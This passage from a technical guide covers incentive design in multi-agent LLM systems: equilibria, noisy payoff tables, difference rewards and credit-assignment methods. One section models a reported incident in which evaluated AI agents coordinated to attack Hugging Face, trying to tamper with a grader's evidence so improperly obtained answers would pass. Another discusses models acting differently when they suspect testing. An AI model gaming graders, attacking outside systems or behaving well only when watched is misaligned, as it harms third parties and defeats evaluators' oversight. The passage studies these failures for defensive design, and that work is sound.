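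The retailer's stock agent found a similar gap when it split its orders into purchases of $9,999. Few people would have listed that behaviour before the approval rule existed. Each new rule can lead to new behaviours, so the developer should repeat the second question after every rule change. A missing arrow is just as serious, because the graphical tests can rule out an incentive only if the graph shows every route by which one variable affects another.

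### Several equilibria

Even a fully specified game may not give a single prediction. Hammond, Fox and colleagues use the example of a worker, equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, who decides whether to go to university. An automated hiring system observes the worker's education but not their temperament. The same payoffs allow three kinds of equilibrium, which give the worker an average of 5, 4 or 3.5 points. The worker never goes to university in the first kind and always goes in the last.

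In their framework, each question therefore has a set of values as its answer, one for each equilibrium. A developer can still ask whether a property holds in every equilibrium, or in at least one. For a safety property, such as the writer always seeing the sub-agents' doubts, the right question is whether it holds in every equilibrium. The price of anarchy is similarly cautious because it uses the worst equilibrium, but it may make a system look bad even when the developer could easily start it in a good one.

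A game may also have no equilibrium of the usual kind if a component forgets. Koller and Milch's diagrams always have at least one such equilibrium under sufficient recall, which means that no agent's own decisions depend on each other in a circle. A component that loses its history between passes, like the absent-minded driver, may not meet this condition.

### The cost of finding equilibria

Ten components with ten possible behaviours each can combine in 10 billion ways. Koller and Milch say that the difficulty of computing equilibria in large games has limited the practical use of game theory. Their diagrams help because a developer can draw a second graph showing which decisions are relevant to which others, divide it into groups of mutually relevant decisions, and solve the groups one after another. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) notes that equilibria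 are easier to compute when this second graph has no cycles. When it has cycles, the decisions within each group must be solved together, and *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) gives an example in which all the decisions form a single group.

When components share a budget, dividing the game into smaller parts tends not to make it easier to solve. For example, if every component writes to one history and loses points when that history fills up, every decision is potentially relevant to every other.

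A developer usually has a particular design in mind and only needs to know whether it is stable. To find out, the developer checks each component's alternatives while keeping the other components fixed. With ten components and nine alternatives each, this takes 90 checks besides the design itself. Wherever a deviation gain is positive, tuning could move the system away from the design. The check doesn't show where the system would end up or whether a better equilibrium exists.

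### Learners that never reach equilibrium

Components may also stop short of equilibrium, or never settle. Nguyen and colleagues' optimiser left all four parts of a prompt blank because it had too few trial runs to justify any change. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, the language models sharing a server did not all request the maximum, although that was always their best response. An equilibrium is where the components' incentives lead if they keep responding to their scores, but reaching it may take longer than the system is in use.

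Hammond, Fox and colleagues' framework allows for players that are only roughly rational, including those that ignore gains below some threshold. Suppose a developer tuning the context-window game accepts a change only if it raises a component's score by more than 1.5 points, because smaller differences could be noise. The largest gain from any single change is 1 point, so all four combinations are stable, and the total stays wherever it started, between 12 and 14. If the developer later runs more tests and lowers the threshold to half a point, only the combination with a total of 12 remains stable, so testing each component more carefully would make the system worse.

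## Testing joint incentives by simulation

The context-window game has a tidy payoff table because its scores are invented. In a real system, a developer usually can't work out in advance how much B's score falls when A passes on raw text, because that depends on the tasks, the models and everything else in the history. But the developer can run the system with and without A passing on raw text and measure the difference. Empirical game-theoretic analysis builds a whole payoff table this way.

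The developer chooses a few behaviours for each component, such as two prompts for a sub-agent, one with an instruction to condense its findings. They then run the system on a set of tasks with every combination of behaviours, and record each component's score on its local objective and the system's score on the system objective. They fill in the table with the average scores and look for equilibria as in the previous section.

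If some components are identical, only the number of them using each behaviour matters. Ten sub-agents with three possible behaviours each can combine in 59,049 ways, but if the sub-agents are interchangeable, the developer has to test only 66 combinations.

### How noise changes the table

Suppose the true scores are those of the context-window game, but the developer doesn't know this and tries each combination on 25 tasks. Scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, so each average has a standard error of 1 point. The developer might get this table, with A's score first:

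| | B condenses | B passes on raw text |
|---|---|---|
| A condenses | 7.6, 7.3 | 5.9, 7.1 |
| A passes on raw text | 7.2, 5.2 | 6.4, 5.6 |

Every estimate is within 1 point of its true value, but the estimates no longer show a dilemma. If B condenses, A seems to do better by condensing too (7.6 against 7.2), and the same goes for B. The developer would conclude that both components will keep condensing under tuning, when each would gain 1 point by switching to raw text while the other condenses.

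Errors like this are common at this sample size. The difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a true gain of 1 point looks like a loss about 24% of the time. The table shows that raw text is always the better choice only if all four comparisons come out right. If the errors are independent, that happens about a third of the time at this sample size and about 91% of the time with 200 tasks per combination.

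Noise can also make a problem appear where there is none. If a component's penalty for condensing is only 1.5 points, condensing is always the better choice, by half a point. With 25 tasks per combination, there is still about a 13% chance that the table will show an equilibrium in which both components pass on raw text. The developer might then redesign objectives that were working.

Testing every combination on the same tasks makes comparisons more reliable and takes less compute than adding runs. Scores often vary mainly because some tasks are harder than others, and this variation cancels out when the developer compares two behaviours on the same task. If repeated runs on one task have a standard deviation of 2 points, using 25 shared tasks reduces the chance of getting the sign of the difference wrong from 24% to about 4%.

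### Adding behaviours to the table

To find behaviours missing from the table, the developer holds all but one component at an equilibrium and trains or tunes the remaining one to maximise its local score. If this produces a better response than any in the table, the developer adds the new behaviour, runs the new combinations, finds the new equilibria and repeats the search.

Suppose the developer has run enough tasks to find the true equilibrium of the context-window game, where both components pass on raw text and score 6. A prompt search for A then discovers truncation, the fixed-length cut-off from the previous section. This raises A's score to 8, so the developer adds truncation for both components:

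| | B condenses | B passes on raw text | B truncates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A condenses | 7, 7 | 5, 8 | 2, 10 |
| A passes on raw text | 8, 5 | 6, 6 | 3, 8 |
| A truncates | 10, 2 | 8, 3 | 5, 5 |

Both components truncate in the new equilibrium. If another search finds no improvement, the process stops.

Failing to find a better response doesn't prove that none exists. A search over a hundred prompts may miss a strategy that reinforcement learning would find, so the search should be at least as thorough as the training or tuning the component will go through. In some games, like the one between the retailer's stock and cash agents, there may be no stable combination of fixed behaviours. The equilibrium is then a random mix of behaviours, and the developer tunes each component against partners drawn from that mix.

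### Improving one component at a time

The developer can test the local improvement assumption directly with less work. They measure the system's score, improve one component by its own measure while holding the rest fixed, and measure the system again. Testing ten components this way takes ten rounds of tuning and eleven measurements of the system. In the context-window game, this test would show, without a payoff table, that the first switch to raw text raises A's score but lowers the total.

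Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of how often local tuning makes a system worse. They compare MASPO, their method for tuning all the agents' prompts together, with SPO, which tunes each agent's prompt separately. They tested both methods on two arrangements of agents and six benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming. SPO raised the average score in both arrangements, but it lowered the system's score in 4 of the 12 combinations of arrangement and benchmark, by 0.4 to 2.4 points. Drops this small could be chance, and SPO changed all the agents' prompts, so the results can't show which agent was responsible.

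Testing components one at a time can miss changes that do harm only in combination. In the version of the context-window game where the history has room for one raw output, switching either component alone from condensing to raw text raises the total from 14 to 17, so each change passes its test. If the developer then makes both, the total falls to 12. It is safer to accept one change, then test the next against the updated system.

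### Cases where local success doesn't help the system

A developer can examine individual tasks instead of averages, looking for those where a component did its own job better but the system did not benefit. Wang and colleagues call these "misalignment cases" and collect them automatically.

To judge a new prompt for one agent, they run the system with the old prompt and the new one, and a language model decides which outputs are better. Let L be 1 if the agent's own output improves and 0 otherwise. Let N be the share of the agents immediately after it whose outputs improve, and let G be 1 if the final answer improves. The new prompt's score on a task is

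R = 0.4L + 0.4N + 0.2G,

and the method averages this over a small batch of tasks. No correct answers are needed. A prompt that improves only the agent's own output scores 0.4, while one that improves the next agent's output and the final answer, but not its own, scores 0.6. The rule is still an imperfect guard against bad local incentives, because a prompt that improves the agent's own output and the next agent's scores 0.8 even if the final answer gets worse. Wang and colleagues tried other weights and found that a relatively low weight on the final answer worked best.

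A task is a misalignment case if L is 1 but either N is below 1 or G is 0. The method gives up to three of these cases to the language model that writes the next round of prompts. The definition can include tasks where nothing went wrong, because the judge may find no improvement when the final answer was already right and stays right. A developer who uses this definition as a test should therefore separate tasks where the final answer got worse from those where it stayed the same.

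The agents all ran on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and judged the prompts. The table shows average accuracy over the six benchmarks.

| Arrangement | Original prompts | SPO | MASPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents work in sequence | 65.3 | 66.6 | 70.4 |
| Agents work in a hierarchy | 68.3 | 69.0 | 71.1 |

Judging prompts by their effects on other agents seems to help. When Wang and colleagues scored each agent only on its own output, the average for the sequential arrangement fell from 70.4 to 67.8, with a drop on every benchmark. The evidence for showing misalignment cases to the prompt writer is weaker. Leaving them out lowered the average to 69.7, but only because of GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The average on the other five benchmarks was slightly higher without the cases (73.1 against 72.8).

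### Strategies that a developer can read

Running every combination of behaviours takes a lot of computation when each action requires a call to a language model. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this computation by having the model choose its strategy in advance. The model reads the rules of a game, describes a strategy in ordinary language, and then turns the description into a short program that plays the game without further calls. A developer can read both the description and the program, and reject a dangerous strategy before deploying it.

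The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half of the prompts asked for a "Collective" strategy that puts the group first, and half for a "Selfish" one that puts the player first. Each attitude had four near-synonyms, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", so that the results wouldn't depend on one word. This produced 9,216 strategies for three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

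- In the public goods game, each contributor gives up 1 point. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all the players.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 points if at least half of the players contribute, and each player who doesn't contribute keeps 1 extra point.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that grows back. If everyone harvests intensively in the first round, nothing is left for the rest of the game.

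Players see only how many others cooperated in the previous round. To compare strategies, the researchers ran each program on all 5,461 histories possible in a four-player game of seven rounds. This is more thorough than reading the code, but the average over histories can mislead because 4,096 of them end just before the final round. Gemini's Selfish strategies for the public goods game looked almost as uncooperative as the other models' on this average, yet they cooperated far more in every round except the last.

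The researchers then mixed each model's Collective and Selfish strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. In the public goods game, groups using Claude's or GPT's strategies did much worse once the share of Collective strategies fell to around 40%. Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was Selfish. A developer could run a similar test by giving some sub-agents the system objective and others only their local objectives, then varying the proportions.

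Finally, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude. After each round of games, every user compares scores with another user chosen at random, and is more likely to copy that user's choice if that user scored higher. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total score and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
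|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

A developer who keeps replacing low-scoring sub-agent prompts with copies of high-scoring ones creates a similar process. The exact percentages shouldn't carry over, because they depend on how strongly users favour better scores and because real components have more than two actions.

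The payoffs in the public goods game also cause part of the effect of group size. A contributor gets back 2/n points for each point it gives up, so its net loss per point is half a point in a group of 4 and about 0.97 points in a group of 64. In the context-window game, by contrast, the gain from passing on raw text is 1 point at any group size.

### What a small test can miss

Group size can change the outcome even when the agents have nothing to gain at each other's expense. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and random pairs keep playing until the group agrees on one word or time runs out.

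To simulate large groups with less computation, the researchers measured how likely a language model was to choose each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories. They checked that sampling from these stored probabilities closely matched the results of calling the models directly, then used the probabilities to draw the agents' choices.

For one pair of words, agents based on GPT-4o started with no clear preference, but the group increasingly favoured one word as it grew:

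| Agents in the group | Chance of settling on the favoured word |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A developer who tested three agents would see a slight lean toward one word and might reasonably treat it as harmless. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. With another pair of words, agents based on Llama 3.1 individually preferred one, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other, a reversal that did not appear in smaller groups.

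Neither word scores better, so these results don't show a loss to the system. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" for a gap between what a group does and what its members initially prefer, not between AI and human values. The pattern resembles the lock-in that Jensen and Lesser describe. If sub-agents settled on one reading of an ambiguous question in this way, a large team might choose the same reading every time, even if it were wrong.

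Willis and colleagues got a similarly surprising result in the common pool game. In groups of 4, Gemini's strategies did well in every mixture of attitudes. In groups of 64, they reached only 50% of the possible welfare even when every strategy was Collective. The two studies give developers good reason to test a system at the size they plan to deploy. If that takes too much computation, stored probabilities or strategies written as programs can make a large test practical, but only for behaviour simple enough to represent that way.

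### Mean field games

When a group is very large, a developer may not need to simulate every member. Flint and colleagues also calculated what happens in an infinitely large group by tracking the share of agents with each possible memory. This is a mean-field method, which replaces the other agents with their average behaviour. Agents in their calculation follow fixed habits, whereas each agent in a mean field game chooses its best response to the average, which must match the agents' choices.

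Suppose 1,000 sub-agents can each run a second search on a shared service. A second search is worth 4 points to the sub-agent that runs it, minus 10m points for delays, where m is the share of sub-agents that run one. If m is 0.2, a second search gains 2 points, so more sub-agents will run one. If m is 0.6, it loses 2 points, so some will stop. At m = 0.4, it gains nothing, so no sub-agent has a reason to change.

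In this equilibrium, 400 sub-agents search and together gain nothing from the service. If only 200 searched, each would gain 2 points, for a total of 400. Finding the equilibrium requires solving for one number instead of 1,000 separate decisions.

If the agents act over time, the developer needs two linked calculations. The first works backwards from the end to find each agent's best action at every moment, given how the average is expected to change. The second works forwards from the start to find how the average changes when agents take those actions. The developer repeats both until the expected and calculated changes in the average match.

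The method ignores each agent's own effect on the average. This is reasonable with 1,000 sub-agents but not with five, where each accounts for a fifth of the average. The method also assumes that agents of the same type are interchangeable and affect each other mainly through the average. It is therefore a poor fit for a research assistant with a planner, a retriever and a few sub-agents.

### A model of the Hugging Face incident

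In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating coordinated and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) models how each agent decides whether and when to join.

In the model, an agent has obtained an answer improperly and gets 1 point if the answer passes. It thinks there is a probability π that the grader will check where the answer came from and reject it, so it expects 1 − π points if it doesn't join. If it joins, it may be able to change the evidence the grader would see, which would raise its expected score to 1, a gain of π. It may also be caught and score nothing, a loss of 1 − π.

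Let ψ be the rate at which an agent can change the evidence alone, and η the rate at which it expects attackers to be caught. If M is the number of agents present, εaM represents the value the agent places on helping the group find a method that works for everyone. Joining is worthwhile at a given moment when

π(ψ + εaM) > (1 − π)η.

Graber proves that no agent joins if π is at or below

π\*\* = η / (η + ψ + εaM̄),

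where M̄ is the largest number of agents present at once. If η is 0.5, ψ is 1 and agents place no value on helping the group, the threshold is one third. Reducing ψ to 0.1 raises it to about 83%. If agents can't change the evidence at all, nobody joins at any belief short of certainty, as long as they see some risk of being caught. Graber admits that this last result is close to true by definition, since the model gives agents no other reason to attack.

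The model's predictions can be tested against data. Graber set the agents' arrival and departure times from a published timeline of 1,206 agents, then tested whether the model reproduced six features of the attack within stated tolerances. The table compares the record with the basic model and with a later version, in which beliefs differ between agents and the times of six discoveries that made attacking more effective are taken from the record.

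| Feature | Record | Basic model | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agents that ever joined | 57% | 54% | 58% |
| Share attacking during a steady 32-hour period | 22% | No steady period | 21% |
| Hour when half of those present were attacking | 129.5 | 129.5 | 131.5 |
| Share attacking near the end | 92% | 71% | 83% |
| Most agents joining in one hour | 100 | 309 | 117 |
| Attackers' median time remaining on arrival, divided by non-attackers' | 3.9 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

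(Hours count from the start of 6 July.)

No version of the model matched all six features. The basic model matched only two, the share that joined and the timing of the main rise. Its average error in the cumulative share of attackers was 0.054, worse than the 0.043 of a simple S-shaped curve with no theory of behaviour. The later version reduced the error to about 0.021 and matched five features, narrowly missing the share attacking near the end.

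The comparison with the S-shaped curve makes the later version look better than it is, because that version received the six discovery times as inputs. When Graber let the simulated population make the discoveries itself, the timing was wrong, because in reality a few leading agents had made them. The later version also removes interaction between agents, so each agent responds only to public discoveries and its own beliefs. This version therefore supports the idea that agents with different beliefs crossed a threshold at different times, but gives little evidence that they were responding to the group's average behaviour.

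A model's fit to one past event is weak evidence for the model. Graber kept the tolerances the same for every version, but chose the features with the record available and designed each refinement to fix an earlier failure. A model with five adjustable numbers and a choice of how beliefs vary has a lot of freedom to match six features. The ratio in the last row is better evidence because Graber never used it to fit the model.

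New data could provide a stronger test. The later work predicts that about a fifth of the agents were almost certain that the grader checked where answers came from, and that a tenth to a fifth did not believe this at all. The agents' transcripts could confirm or contradict this. Another test would compare agents that arrived at the same hour and had the same time remaining. If those that received assignments from the leading agents joined earlier or more often than the others, the assumption that ordinary agents were interchangeable would be wrong.

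The incident also shows a limit of payoff tables. According to OpenAI, the grader it used did not check where answers came from, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores. A table of measured scores would have shown no gain from attacking. When components reason about their goals at run time, a developer has to consider both the real scoring rule and the one the components infer.

### Testing in stages

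Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing for systems run by one organisation, each of which exposes the organisation to more potential harm than the last:

1. Simplified simulations give early clues about how agents handle coordination and trade-offs.
2. Sandboxed tests use realistic constraints but keep the system isolated from the outside world.
3. A pilot puts the system to real use on a small scale, with extra safety controls and human oversight.
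4. Full deployment continues with monitoring for known failures and ways to discover new ones.

If the results of one stage contradict earlier results, the developer should find out why before moving on. For example, if sub-agents share a search service without trouble in simulation but overload it in the sandbox, the simulation may have left out retries.

Reid and colleagues consider simulation the main tool for testing before deployment, because agents may act differently after several rounds of messages than at the start. But simulations often simplify the available actions, clean up the inputs and stop before agents have adapted to each other. The simulated agents should have the same prompts and tools as the deployed ones, since even a small change in a prompt's wording effectively creates a different agent. Reid and colleagues suggest rewording the prompts without changing their meaning,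 to see whether the group's behaviour changes.

Reid and colleagues also suggest multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor, which the developer chooses by judgement. If 2% of simulated runs fail and the factor is 3, the estimate for deployment is 6%. This doesn't work if no run fails, because any multiple of zero is zero. After 100 runs without a failure, the true rate in simulation could still plausibly be as high as 3%, so it would be better to multiply 3% by the factor, which gives 9%. For rare failures, they recommend deliberately creating difficult conditions, such as contradictory goals or a malfunctioning agent, instead of waiting for them to occur.

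A pilot can also give false reassurance, because people usually supervise it more closely than the final system and may fix coordination problems without reporting them. If an editor adds missing warnings during the pilot, the developer may never learn that the sub-agents tend to leave them out. Recording every human correction and then gradually reducing supervision would make such problems easier to see.

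### Do models behave in tests as they do in use?

A conventional retriever cannot detect whether a query comes from a test. It may still behave differently in use if real queries differ from the test queries, but a developer can reduce this problem by testing it on a sample of real ones. A language model can also respond to signs that it is being tested. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had read the published description of their benchmark and reasoned at length about how the grader worked. Such agents might check their sources carefully only when they expect to be graded.

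Test design can also create a gap. Flint and colleagues asked each language model to predict the choices of "Player 1" as an outside observer, partly to avoid triggering the model's safety training. A model's prediction about a player may differ from what it would do as the player. Willis and colleagues had models commit to a strategy before the game, but a deployed agent can reconsider at every step. Neither study shows how large these differences are.

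Reid and colleagues warn that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its action, so comparing its behavior in the sandbox and in a pilot is more informative than asking it why it acted. A developer could replay real tasks in the sandbox, remove any mention of grading, and measure how often sub-agents check their sources, condense their output or report doubts. If sub-agents check sources on 90% of tasks in the sandbox but only 60% in a pilot with similar tasks, the payoff table describes components that behave differently from the ones in use.

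## Changing the objectives so that local gains help the system

When tests show that components gain in ways that harm the system, the developer can change how they are scored. Giving every component the system's score would remove the conflict, but that score arrives late and doesn't show what each component contributed. Developers therefore usually keep a more local score and try to remove only the gains that harm the system.

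### Difference rewards

Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, describe David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer's work on collectives as the study of how to reward individual agents so that a decentralised system does well on one overall measure. The difference reward comes from this work. It equals the system's score minus the score the system would have had if this component had taken a fixed default action:

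Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(dᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

Here G is the system's score, aᵢ is the component's action, a₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's actions and dᵢ is the default.

Wolpert and Tumer wanted a local reward to have two properties. One is factoredness, which means that if the other components stay the same, a component can raise its own reward only by changes that also raise the system's score. The difference reward has this property because the component's action does not affect the subtracted term, so any change in the action changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount.

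The other property is learnability, a component's ability to detect its own effect on its reward despite what the others do. The full system score is factored but hard to learn from. In a context-window game with ten components, one component switching to raw text lowers the total by 17 points. If the other nine choose at random, their choices make the total vary with a standard deviation of about 25 points. With 100 components, this noise is about five times as large as one component's own effect. But if the default is to condense, the difference reward in the ten-component game is 0 for condensing and −17 for raw text, whatever the others do. The noise disappears completely only because the harms in this game are additive.

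With two components, passing on raw text always lowers the total by 1, so the difference reward is −1 for raw text and 0 for condensing, which removes the dilemma. Condensing still scores higher if the developer chooses a different default and compares the total with what the other component would score alone. The reward is then 7 for condensing and 6 for raw text if the other component condenses, and 5 for condensing and 4 for raw text if it doesn't.

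The subtracted term is hard to compute because the developer has to simulate a run that never happened. In a chain of ten steps that use the same amount of compute, replacing one component's output means rerunning every later step. Doing this for all ten components takes 45 extra steps, and the developer has to repeat the runs because language models' outputs vary from run to run. A poor default output also adds noise. For example, a blank message from a sub-agent may disrupt the output of a writer component in ways that no real message would.

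### Charges, quotas and shared weights

Subtracting 2 points from a component's score for each raw output it produces removes the dilemma without any reruns. If the other component condenses, raw text now scores 6 and condensing scores 7. If the other component doesn't condense, raw text scores 4 and condensing scores 5, so condensing is the better choice in both cases.

Any charge above 1 would do this, but 2 is best because it equals the harm that a raw output does to the other component. Suppose condensing takes 5 points from one component instead of 3. Its raw output does only 4 points of harm in total, so the system is better off if this component passes on raw text. With a charge of 2, the component does so because raw text still leaves it 1 point better off than condensing, but a charge of 4 would make it condense.

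A quota is simpler because the surrounding software rejects raw output over the limit, and nobody has to estimate the harm. But a blanket ban would force even the component that loses 5 points by condensing to do so. In the version of the game where the history has room for one raw output, a quota of one gives the best total.

The developer could also score each component on (1 − w) times its own result plus w times the other component's result. If B condenses, A scores 7 by condensing and 8 − 3w by passing raw text. If B passes raw text, A scores 5 + 3w by condensing and 6 by passing raw text. Condensing is better in both cases when w is above 1/3. More generally, an action that raises a component's own result by g points and lowers the other's by h points reduces that component's score when w exceeds g/(g + h).

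These repairs differ in how well they handle actions that nobody listed. Truncation, the fixed-length cut-off described earlier, raises A's score by 3 points and lowers B's by 5 compared with condensing. The table shows A's score when B condenses.

| Scoring rule | A condenses | A passes on raw text | A truncates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Charge of 2 per raw output | 7 | 6 | 10 |
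| Weight of 0.35 on B's score | 7 | 6.95 | 7.2 |
| Weight of 0.4 on B's score | 7 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Difference reward | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The penalty applies only to raw output, so it does not discourage truncation, and a quota on length would encourage it. A weight works only if it is large enough to offset the local gain from any harmful action available. The difference reward discourages truncation even if the developer did not anticipate it, as long as the system's score falls when material is missing.

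### How much of its own score a component can keep

Every increase in the weight w adds more of the other components' noise to the score, which is a reason to look for the smallest weight that works rather than choose a large one to be safe.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study this problem for n players who each keep a share s of their reward and divide the rest equally among the others. Player i ends up with

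rᵢ′ = s·rᵢ + ((1 − s)/(n − 1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ.

A dilemma counts as resolved when the behaviour that maximises the total is dominant for every player. The game's symmetrical self-interest level is the largest share that players can keep while still resolving the dilemma. With two components, w is 1 − s, so the level for the context-window game is 2/3.

At s = 1/n, every player receives the average reward. This resolves any game that fits the paper's definition of a social dilemma, which requires cooperation to raise the total reward whatever the others do. The game with room for one raw output doesn't qualify, because A's raw text raises the total if B condenses. In that game, no value of s can make the same behaviour best for the system in every case.

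Players can sometimes keep more of their own rewards if they don't share equally with everyone. In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting earns 1 point and cooperating gives the other player 3, each player can keep 3/4 of its reward without gaining by defecting. With three players, if each act of cooperation splits the 3 points between the other two, the share falls to 3/5. But if the players stand in a circle and all 3 points go to the next one, each can keep 3/4 again by giving the remaining quarter only to the player who benefits it. Willis and colleagues use a linear program, a standard optimisation method, to find the best way to share rewards. In a research assistant, this would mean adding part of the writer's score to the retriever's. If the writer has no effect on the retriever, the retriever's score doesn't need to count towards the writer's.

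#### Socially-Weighted Alignment

Mumcu and Yilmaz's Socially-Weighted Alignment applies a weight λ at run time, without further training. Each agent rates its possible actions by (1 − λ)Rᵢ + λW/n, where Rᵢ is its own score and W is the sum of all n agents' scores. Because W includes the agent's own score, the other agent's score in a pair gets a weight of only λ/2.

In their shared-budget game, with severity β, an extra unit of use above capacity changes this blended score by

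(1 − λ)(1 − β/n) + λ(1 − β)/n.

The agent has no reason to take the extra unit when this is zero or negative, which means

λ ≥ (n − β)/(n − 1).

In the context-window game, n = 2 and β = 4/3, so the threshold is λ = 2/3. This puts a weight of 1/3 on the other component, as before.

The effect of team size depends on how the harm spreads. With β = 1.6, the threshold rises from 0.85 for five agents to about 0.994 for 100, because each agent in the larger team bears a smaller fraction of the harm it causes. In the context-window game, a raw output lowers every component's score by 2 points however many components there are, so components can keep two thirds of their own score in a team of any size.

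Mumcu and Yilmaz tested weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with five agents, a capacity of 20 and episodes of 20 rounds. With β = 1.6, overload fell most sharply near the predicted threshold of 0.85, though the decline was gradual for some of the five language models and abrupt for others. When they raised β to 3 for one model, which should lower the threshold to 0.5, overload disappeared at weights of about 0.5 and above.

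A formula made the agents' final choices, so this is mainly a test of the formula. The test also differed slightly from the theory, because an agent's private score counted its own use but not its share of the harm from overload. The weight at which agents cut back therefore also depended on how the researchers scaled the two scores. Their method also needs a reasonable estimate of the group's welfare, which is easy to get for a shared budget but hard for something like a debate.

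#### Learning the weights

In D3C, agents learn the weights during training. Each agent controls how its own loss is divided among all the agents, and trains on the mixture it receives. Each agent starts by keeping 99% of its own loss. It then tries a small change in the division for a random number of training steps. If its loss rises, it moves the division in the opposite direction, and otherwise it leaves the division alone. Gemp and colleagues derive this rule from an upper bound on the price of anarchy, but the bound covers only behaviours close to the agents' current learning path.

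One test of D3C uses a road network with four drivers. Without a shortcut, the drivers spread out and each takes 65 minutes. When the shortcut is added, each driver saves time by using it, whatever the others do, but when all four use it the journey takes 80 minutes. Ordinary learners end up with this slower journey, while the average with D3C is close to the best possible. In another test, two agents collect coins and can take each other's, but the owner loses more than the taker gains. Agents using D3C approached the best combined score but sometimes went back to taking each other's coins.

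D3C suits agents that no central authority controls. In the coin game, Gemp and colleagues treated the performance of agents trained directly on the total as the best achievable. A developer who can calculate the total has less reason to let the components work out their own weights.

### Learning local rewards from the system's score

Optimas, the method introduced earlier for tuning each component with its own learned reward, doesn't ask the developer to work out the harms or weights. Its requirement for component k's reward rₖ is that for any input xₖ and any two possible outputs y⁺ and y⁻,

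rₖ(xₖ, y⁺) ≥ rₖ(xₖ, y⁻) implies E[R | y⁺] ≥ E[R | y⁻].

R is the system's score, and the expectation averages over the randomness of the later components. Wu and colleagues call this local-global alignment. It resembles factoredness, except that the reward only has to rank outputs correctly, not measure how much they help.

To collect training data, they sample two outputs from component k, run the downstream components repeatedly on each, and prefer the output with the higher average system score. The reward model, a language model with a separate final layer for each component, learns to score the preferred output higher.

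These rewards can go out of date when another component changes. Suppose the retriever's reward gives higher scores to long lists of passages, and the developer then tunes the writer to use only the first few. Long lists no longer help, so the retriever's reward is wrong. Components after the writer also start to receive text unlike anything their rewards were trained on. Optimas therefore collects a small batch of new pairs after each change and updates the rewards using these and some older pairs. It accepts a change to a component only if the system's score improves on a small validation set.

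Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems. The scores below use a different measure for each kind of task, and higher is better.

| System | Before tuning | Best other tuning method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Questions needing several documents | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
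| Writing code | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

They report an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best baseline, but they don't always compare with the best baseline. For product recommendation, they compare with the untuned system, although another method did slightly better. For writing code, they compare with another tuning method, although the untuned system did better. Using the best alternative for every task gives an average gain of about 10.6%, which is still substantial.

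Optimas used the equivalent of about 710 full runs per system on average, slightly fewer than the two main alternatives. Its learned rewards ranked pairs of outputs correctly 78% of the time on average, from 65% for medical questions to 91% for code. GPT-4o, given 20 examples and asked to judge the same outputs, did no better than chance. Developers who use a language model to judge whether one component's output will help the rest of the system may therefore get unreliable judgments.

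Wu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, Optimas converges to a point where changing any single component cannot raise the system's score. This point is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which every component receives that score, but it may still be a poor arrangement, as in the example of prose and tables. Testing changes to pairs of components could find the better arrangement, but it takes many more runs. With ten components and nine alternatives for each, there are 90 single changes and 3,645 changes to pairs.

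### Credit within training

Reinforcement learning introduces another problem when it turns rewards into updates. GRPO, a common method, compares each attempt at a question with the average attempt, as in the training that produced lazy agents. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this comparison can go wrong when some agents take part in only some of the attempts.

Suppose a system makes ten attempts at a question, and seven succeed. A search agent takes part in five of them, of which two succeed. Training scores each attempt by subtracting the average result and dividing by the standard deviation, so each success counts for +0.65 and each failure for −1.53. The search agent's five scores add up to about −3.3, so training discourages most of what it did, even if it searched well and only joined attempts that were already going badly.

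Dr. MAS uses the average and standard deviation of only the attempts in which an agent took part, counting an attempt more than once if the agent acted several times. In the example, successes now count for +1.22, failures for −0.82, and the total is zero. Feng and colleagues show that under the ordinary method, the average squared size of agent k's updates contains the factor

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²)/σ²,

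where μ and σ describe all the attempts, and μₖ and σₖ describe agent k's. The factor is about 1.57 in the example, but it can become very large and make training unstable. Under Dr. MAS it is always 1.

This makes a shared reward easier to learn from but leaves the objective unchanged, so it can't fix a system score that rewards the wrong thing. It needs no extra runs, although the averages will be unreliable for an agent that rarely takes part.

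The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts per question. The mathematics system had a solver and a verifier, and the search system had a verifier, a searcher and an answerer.

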